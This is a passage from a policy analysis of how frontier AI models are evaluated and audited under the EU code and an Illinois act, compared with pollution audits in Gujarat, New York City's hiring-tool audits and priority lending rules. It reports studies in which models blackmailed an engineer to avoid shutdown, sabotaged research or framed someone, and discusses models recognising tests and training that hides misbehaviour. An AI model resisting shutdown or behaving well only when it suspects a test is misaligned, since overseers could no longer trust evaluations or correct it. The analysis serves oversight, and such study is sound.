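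The EU code deals with this by requiring evaluators to match the skill and resources of likely misusers and the tools that customers will use. They must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the scores. If a model refuses every dangerous question, for example, the evaluators have measured its safeguards but not the knowledge someone could get from it by removing them.

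The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded flexible limits on the length of the model's work in cybersecurity tests, and results over five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a comparison can reveal sparse reporting, but it can't distinguish a company that tested thoroughly and published little from one that hardly tested.

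Developers may therefore hold back effort to get a better result, though this has not been documented. They could also do so unintentionally, because a team with a fixed release date and a limited computing budget has to stop at some point and has little reason to continue if the latest score is reassuring.

### Testing an earlier version

Outside evaluators usually have to start testing before a model is finished so that they can report before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. This practice is normal and causes no trouble if the final version is nearly the same. But further training, a new tool or more computation per answer can give a model abilities it lacked during the test.

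Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessment's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A single test before release has the same weakness as a lending quota that a regulator checks only on 31 March. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, the EU code requires it to complete a new assessment before the change reaches the market. The code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and more computing power. But the developer first decides whether a change is material.

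A developer can also rely on tests of a different model. The code lets developers skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any new kind of danger. The exemption saves effort on small or specialised models, but a new flagship would rarely qualify.

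This exemption has two weak points. A model on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having gone through the code's full assessment. A model that uses the exemption can also become the reference for the next one if it completes the rest of the assessment. A series of minor gains could then add up to a large one without an outside evaluator seeing any of the models. This is an inference from the code's text, and no developer is known to have done it. The code also withdraws the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

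### Training towards the test

The best evidence that a model can pass a test without becoming safer in general comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company showed that, in a fictional scenario, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this.

The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They used models whose original training predated publication of the blackmail scenario, so it could not have appeared in that training data. The sizes below are in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

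| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice set, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises them, while in the test the AI itself has to act. The advice set was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like cases but worked as well. Most of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

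A separate automated audit tested for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce it, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score among the models that Kutasov and colleagues compared. A regulator who saw only the results from the three scenarios, about 1% for both models, could not have told which had improved more widely.

The same thing happened in a commercial product. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

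Other broad training also improved behavior in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through a later stage of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training could adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Examples of good conduct therefore do not determine how a model will act in situations the examples leave out.

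Training towards a test has been documented, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. Anthropic's researchers tried it because it was the obvious way to fix a fault they had found. They now call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a model's weakness to one particular trick. Their experiments mainly used Anthropic's smaller models and tested behaviour, so they do not show how often other companies train towards tests or whether doing so makes capability tests less reliable in the same way.

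### Reporting results that trigger no decision

If a developer's framework promises only that managers will consider test results, the developer can run a good test, report it accurately and release the model regardless of the results.

In the closest documented case, xAI released its coding model even though the model had exceeded the framework's limit on MASK. People disagree about whether xAI ignored its rule or read it differently.

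California also excludes some bad test results from incident reporting. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, because a developer that had to report every such finding would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. But the state may then learn of the finding only through a summary that the developer writes.

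### When a model recognises the test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that in 96% of cases the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that the model mentioned this possibility more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra also found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

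Evaluators cannot assume that a model that suspects a test will behave as it would elsewhere, though it may, and this doubt makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models are unsafe. Safe models always pass a certain test, and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time if they do not recognise it. In that case, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 2.2%.

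In the worst case, an unsafe model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If such a model recognises half of all tests, a pass reduces the chance that the tested model is unsafe only to 6.3%. If it recognises 96%, the chance is 9.7%, and evaluators have learned almost nothing. The institute's figure measures whether Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, not whether it then behaves differently, so it does not show that the model is close to this worst case.

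A failed test is still informative when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that misbehaves despite that suspicion is at least as worrying as one that misbehaves without it. Test recognition therefore matters most for rules that treat a pass as permission to release. The EU code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to account for the limits of their tests when setting their safety margin. It does not specify how large that margin should be when a model recognises nearly every test.

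### Secret tests and outside testers

Anthropic's wider audit was informative partly because the model had not been trained to pass it. A regulator could get the same benefit by keeping some tests secret from developers. The EU code partly protects such tests by barring developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission.

Other scientists cannot check a secret test for mistakes, and a developer cannot properly contest a result without seeing the questions. Secret tests also become less useful once a developer learns what its model did wrong and trains against it, because the test has then become part of the training. Even if a test is secret, a model may still suspect that it is being tested. As a compromise, the code requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant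 evaluation, which officials can inspect without publishing.

Outside testers can catch a badly chosen test if they are free to use their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and checking its claims by different methods. Repeating the developer's test can reveal errors in how the developer ran it, but a tester who does only that will miss whatever the test misses. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures. They write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A tester's independence also depends on who pays them.

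Many outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can only send prompts and read the answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to study a model's internal workings to find hidden risks. The EU code provides for deeper access where appropriate, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

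Developers object that such access endangers their secrets. The objection has some force, because each additional person with access to an unprotected model could leak it or lose control of an account. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and suggest showing the most sensitive ones to a few auditors on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This would protect the developer, but the public would have to trust the auditors without seeing their evidence.

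Developers can also argue that the law lets them rely on internal testing. The AI Act's preamble, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, allows "internal or independent external testing". One lobbying submission on a draft of the code asked the Commission to make outside assessment voluntary for that reason. The final code kept the requirement but made an exception for developers that search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, as long as they take the extra uncertainty into account. A developer could conceivably offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then use this exception, though none is known to have tried.

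### Retesting after changes

Retesting addresses the problem of relying on tests of earlier versions, but its main drawback is delay. A developer that updated its model every month and gave evaluators the code's 20 business days each time would always be testing. In the earlier invented example, each delay would cost about $307 million in sales.

The delay is shorter if evaluators work while engineers finish other tasks, and few updates need the full process. A less burdensome rule would require quick automated tests after every change, and a full assessment only when those results change or the developer adds something significant, such as a new tool. The EU code takes roughly this approach. It also requires a new report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, unless their abilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month.

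The government needs enough staff to read these reports. Otherwise, the developer's own view of what counts as a material change would go largely unchallenged. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also suggested reviewing the code about every two years, with guidance in between.

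The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This objection applies less to a rule that requires retesting after certain kinds of change, because such a rule doesn't specify which test to use.

### Decisions set in advance

A developer that decides what a bad result means only after seeing it can always find a reason to go ahead. To prevent this, the developer can write down before the test what result would count as bad and how it would respond. The EU code requires a developer to describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The developer must also list, in its report on each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

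Developers worry that false alarms would then block safe models. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A rule that any flag stops the release would therefore block most safe models. If a flag counted only after a second independent test of the same accuracy confirmed it, the chance of blocking a safe model would fall to about 5%.

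However, requiring a second test to confirm the first lets more real dangers through. If each test catches 90% of them and the tests miss dangers independently, both will catch only 81%. The second test also takes time, and the developer may be tempted to search it for reasons to dismiss the first.

A binding threshold also puts pressure on the people who interpret the tests, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's earlier policy. Responding in steps would reduce that pressure. An initial flag could limit the model to vetted customers while evaluators run the second test, and only a confirmed danger would keep it off the market. The code permits this, since it lists restricted access alongside withdrawal and recall. The developer would lose less by finding a danger, so it would have less reason to choose a test that could not find one.

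## Audits chosen and paid for by the audited firm

A developer that sets its own thresholds and interprets its own test results needs someone outside the company to check its work. In Illinois, from 2028, the developer will choose and pay an auditor to do this. Companies hire their financial auditors the same way, and the arrangement gives an auditor a reason to be lenient with its client.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for five more years. If a critical report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, writing one costs the auditor about $400,000 in expected profit. Suppose also that a false report, if exposed, would cost the auditor $5 million in other business. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly only if the chance of exposure was above 8%.

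Auditors can attract business by being known as lenient, even if no client asks for leniency. If both sides expect a clean report, the auditor can also cut its price by collecting less evidence. But auditors have a reason to be strict too, because a clean report from an auditor known for accuracy is worth more to a company with nothing to hide.

A narrow scope can protect a client even when the auditor is honest. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework can catch broken promises, but will find few problems at a company that made few promises. This gives developers another reason to write vague frameworks.

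### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential hire a certified audit firm, which visits in three seasons each year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

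Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
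- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

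Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers measure how often auditors had reported falsely under each system.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The figures for airborne particles were worse, with auditors putting 7% of plants over the limit and repeat checks putting 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a number would have good reason to choose one in that band, because the plant would pass without looking too clean.

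The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, because 39% of the particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

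The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. However, Duflo and colleagues found other evidence that those readings were genuine.

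Better audits hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limit, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution, since the regulator was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

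### Why the reform works as a package

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks together, with the accuracy bonus following in the second year. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement. There were too few plants to test each one separately.

The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If someone checks the work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little cannot afford to take the measurements.

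The bonus probably had its own effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old rules. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else could have changed at the same time.

A legislature that copies only one part of the reform, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, cannot count on the same improvement. The benefits may also fade. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends mostly on assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

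AI audits would be harder to check than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which a second engineer can repeat. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so paying auditors to agree with a second opinion could reward conformity. Repeat checks would work best on questions with definite answers, such as whether the developer ran a promised test, on which version of the model, and how many times.

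There are also few frontier developers, so one client could provide a large share of an auditor's income, and the threat of losing that client would put more pressure on the auditor than it did in Gujarat. An auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works, and for such companies Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for longer than a year.

### New York City's hiring audits

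New York City has applied the same model to software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer cannot use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless it arranges an independent bias audit and notifies candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The employer must renew the audit every year and post the results on its website.

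The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often*

If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for investigation. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

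For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job applicants in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters treat it, so they cannot distinguish employers that are exempt from those that are ignoring the law. The study calls this problem "null compliance". Of the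 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers posted looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a posted report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

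The most likely explanation is that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. Even an honest audit does the public little good if the client can withhold it. The law gave employers a reason to do so, because a full year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more.

A year later, few audits had appeared. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

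### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

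Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those problems included audit quality and auditor independence. Their company sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help but rarely did. It also relied mainly on complaints, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

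The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. So even with private audits, the state still needs its own experts who can recognise a bad audit.

Illinois will probably avoid null compliance, because its audit duty depends on a developer's revenue and the computing power it used for training, not on how its staff use a score. The state must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders will know which companies should have audits.

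### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes companies pay for their own audits, but it gives the auditor a wider job. The requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year an auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing the risks its service creates and limiting them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The auditor can therefore fault a company for having a weak plan, even if the company followed it.

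The platform still chooses the auditor, but the act rules out any firm that has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, or that has audited it for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't.

Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and several contained negative opinions, so auditors chosen and paid by their clients evidently do report some breaches. But without repeat checks like those in Gujarat, the number of negative opinions can't show how many breaches the auditors missed.

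### The Illinois audit

The text of the Illinois act published by the state's General Assembly calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", but summaries of the act differ on what the auditor will examine. DLA Piper describes audits of AI "models". Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the audit report must evaluate compliance with the act. The technology vendor Carahsoft says the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework.

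Section 10 contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting, disclosure statements and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them directly. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, so the audit still covers part of incident handling.

Another clause of the act makes this reading less certain. It lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The drafters may therefore have thought that their own audit covered incident reporting.

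Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or to test a model. An auditor can get closer to the substance only through the section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because checking compliance means comparing the developer's public statements with the evidence inside the company. An ambitious auditor could use this comparison to challenge a claim that a model is safe, but a cautious one could simply confirm that the documents exist and that staff followed the stated procedures.

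The developer hires the auditor each year and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the results. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The auditor's hope of being rehired cannot count, since the act expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit. The act does not limit how many years the same auditor can serve, whereas Gujarat's failed audit system had a three-year limit.

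The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions could make the audit hard to check later, because a second reviewer needs a record of what the auditor saw.

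The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it.

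Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make the redactions the act permits. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The developer therefore can't withhold a bad audit entirely, the way New York employers apparently did, but it decides first what readers see.

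### What follows from a bad report

In Illinois, a critical audit report does not in itself lead to a fine. The state's act penalises the same failures as California's, plus the failure to have an audit. If the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can use the finding as evidence in a suit for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. If the auditor finds poor internal controls but no breach, the developer can publish the criticism and carry on as before. Unlike a European platform, it doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

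The act sets no penalty for the auditor. An auditor that overlooked a serious breach might be sued or lose its reputation, but it holds no licence that Illinois could revoke.

In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution at the plants that risked losing their electricity. A $1 million fine is a much weaker threat to a company with billions in revenue. A bad report in Illinois could still lead to lawsuits or lost customers. These risks could make developers more careful, but they also make a lenient auditor more valuable, as New York's employers found.

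### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would give auditors a much wider task. They would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

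The proposal grades audits by how much a reader can conclude from them, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
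| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale is useful because two auditors can both find a developer compliant when one has read a few documents and the other has questioned staff and inspected records. The Illinois act does not specify a level. Its rules on access and internal controls resemble parts of AAL-2, but its audit has the narrower purpose of checking compliance, which an auditor could do without evaluating the company's risks. The act also requires a description of the auditor's methods, which should help readers tell how much the auditor did, unless the developer redacts too much of it.

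Illinois requires only an annual audit, which can also go out of date long before the next one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of systems that change quickly.

Their proposal would go further than Illinois in several ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

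| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | Open, but with standard terms to prevent shopping |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer | Other payment models to be explored |
| Who repeats the work | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody is required to | Some form of credible oversight |

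Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if governments adopted it. This is a reason to examine the argument for private auditors carefully, though they also know a great deal about what current assessments miss.

### Public inspectors and private auditors

The government could instead do the checking itself. The Reserve Bank of India examines how banks classify their loans using its own inspectors, whom a bank cannot replace if it dislikes their findings. These inspectors found the farm loans at ICICI that did not fully meet the rules.

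The Reserve Bank also uses outside auditors, who certify that a loan has not been counted twice. Whether it has been is a factual question, and an inspector can later check the answer against the records of the banks involved. The certificate does not show that the borrower was a farmer or that the loan was no larger than the farm needed. India leaves those judgements to its inspectors, while Illinois gives similar judgements to a private auditor and has officials read the result.

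The strongest argument for the Illinois approach is the need for expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should not have to supply all the technical knowledge, staff and speed that frontier AI requires. A generalist can learn to read a farm-loan file, but fewer people can tell whether a test revealed everything a model can do. AI companies can also pay those people far more than a state can. Private auditors could work for several states at once.

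Public inspection also has a mixed record. Gujarat's court had lost faith in it, and the Reserve Bank took more than a decade to act on ICICI's loans. An inspector whom the firm doesn't pay may still have too many cases, too little training, or a superior who doesn't want trouble with a large employer.

Private assessors can also be frank. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's risk report even though it depended on Anthropic for access to unpublished material. But Anthropic chose to cooperate, and a company expecting a worse review could have refused. Illinois removes that option by requiring an audit, although the developer can still choose a less demanding auditor than METR.

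The Gujarat reform suggests a way to combine the two. Private firms kept doing the audits, but the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and someone else repeated part of the work. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its act. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state assign an auditor from an approved list. It would have to amend the act, which now requires the developer to hire its own auditor.

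The state would not need to repeat many audits. If the act covered five developers, repeating one randomly chosen audit a year would give each auditor a 20% chance of being checked, the same as in Gujarat. In the invented example at the start of this section, an auditor who expected an 8% chance of exposure would report honestly. One repeat audit a year would create that chance if repeat audits exposed at least two in five of the false reports they checked. The state would need a second team of experts for only one audit a year. It would also need the full records from the first audit, which a developer can now stop the auditor from copying or taking away.

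## Whether closing the loopholes produced more of the intended lending

Inspectors and auditors can check whether a bank followed a rule, but not whether the rule did any good. Closing a loophole may raise the compliance that banks report without increasing lending to the intended borrowers, and it may increase that lending without making the borrowers better off. The Philippines has the clearest figures on reported compliance, and India has the best evidence on borrowers. The United States has little evidence either way because a court blocked its most ambitious fix before it took effect.

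### Philippine banks after the 2022 law

Credit counted towards the Philippine farm quota grew by 7% in the year to June 2022, reaching ₱848 billion, according to Manila Bulletin's *Banks’ Agri-Agra loans total P848 B end-June* (2022). A year later, under the replacement law, the total was ₱3.1 trillion.

Banks could hardly have made that many new farm loans. Judging by the totals in Inquirer's *Banks ramped up agri lending in H1*, all bank lending grew by about ₱1 trillion that year. Even if all of that had gone to farmers, it would explain less than half of the increase. Unless banks cut their other lending sharply, the rest came from loans they already had, from bonds and other assets, or from the provision that counts some loans ten times. A central bank official quoted in PIDS's *Fintech firms key to agri MSME lending* said compliance was very high "because the new law broadened the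 definition", citing loans to firms that build water systems as an example.

The percentage then rose again because the law's new base excludes funds raised before August 2023, which cut the amount required of banks by nine-tenths. Amounts in the table are in trillions of pesos. The 2025 figures come from the Inquirer and from Cigaral's *Banks ramped up agri lending as of Q3*.

| Date | Loanable funds | Required (25%) | Counted towards the quota | Share of loanable funds |
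|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 10.3% |
| June 2023 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 36.4% |
| June 2024 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 192.4% |
| June 2025 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 104.2% |
| September 2025 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 101.8% |

Between June 2023 and June 2024, reported compliance rose fivefold while the credit counted toward it fell by more than ₱1 trillion. If the quota still covered the older funds, the reported credit would have been roughly 19% of the total in June 2024 and 23% in September 2025, below the requirement even under the wider definition. The true shares could be higher, because a bank with a small quota has little reason to document every qualifying loan.

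Farm lending itself did not jump comparably. In 2024 agriculture received 17% of lending by rural and cooperative banks but at most 3% of lending by commercial, thrift and digital banks, according to the Rural Bankers Research and Development Foundation's *Philippine Rural and Cooperative Banking System Quarterly Report 4th Quarter of 2024* (2025). The foundation represents rural banks, which the comparison favours, but it took the figures from the central bank. Three percent of all bank loans would be about ₱0.4 trillion, a quarter of what banks counted towards the quota in June 2024. Farming and fishing had 2.4% of bank lending in May 2020, so their share can't have risen much. These figures exclude loans to food processors and irrigation firms, which may also help farmers.

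The old obstacles to lending also remain. Cigaral reports that banks still worry about typhoons and failed harvests, that many farmers can't meet basic credit criteria, and that banks prefer a mortgage on land or buildings as security. Banks told the central bank that loan guarantees and crop insurance would encourage them to lend more, but the 2022 law ended the use of penalty money for both.

The sixfold fall in penalties fits a quota that became easier to meet. No study appears to have measured whether farmers' incomes rose.

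### What Indian firms did with extra credit

India changed its definition of a priority borrower twice in two years, which gave economists an unusually good test. Until January 1998, a manufacturer counted as small-scale industry if its plant and machinery had cost less than 6.5 million rupees. The government then raised the limit to 30 million, about $670,000 at the time, and in January 2000 cut it to 10 million. Some fairly large firms therefore gained eligibility and then lost it, for reasons unrelated to their performance.

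In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?*, Banerjee and Duflo (2014) used the loan files of 249 firms at one state-owned bank to compare how fast the bank raised each group's credit limit, the most a firm could borrow for its day-to-day costs. The bottom row comes from a separate database of larger companies.

| Plant and machinery (million rupees) | Counted as priority | Growth in limit, 1996–97 | 1998–99 | 2000–02 |
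|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.5 | Throughout | 11% | 7.5% | 7% |
| 6.5 to 10 | From 1998 | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 to 30 | 1998 and 1999 only | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| Larger firms (fixed assets of 30 to 450) | Never | 14% | 6% | 15% |

Credit to the firms in the third row rose when they became eligible and stalled when they lost eligibility, while credit to the never-eligible firms did the opposite. The interest rate newly eligible firms paid did not change relative to the rate other firms paid, so they borrowed more because the bank offered more. They must therefore have wanted more credit before they became eligible.

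A firm that can already borrow all it wants will use cheap bank credit to repay more expensive loans, and its output will barely change. These firms expanded instead, with sales and profits growing faster after 1998 and more slowly after 2000. Banerjee and Duflo estimate that 10% more bank credit raised sales by about 7.5%. Each extra rupee of credit added 0.89 rupees to profit after interest. Some other difference between large and small firms could explain one of these changes, but to explain both, it would have had to reverse when the policy did.

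So mandated credit can do a lot of good. But the study covers only one bank and its existing clients, and the exact return depends on assumptions about how the firms produce. The gains also went to firms that had been too large to qualify under the original limit.

### Where the credit came from

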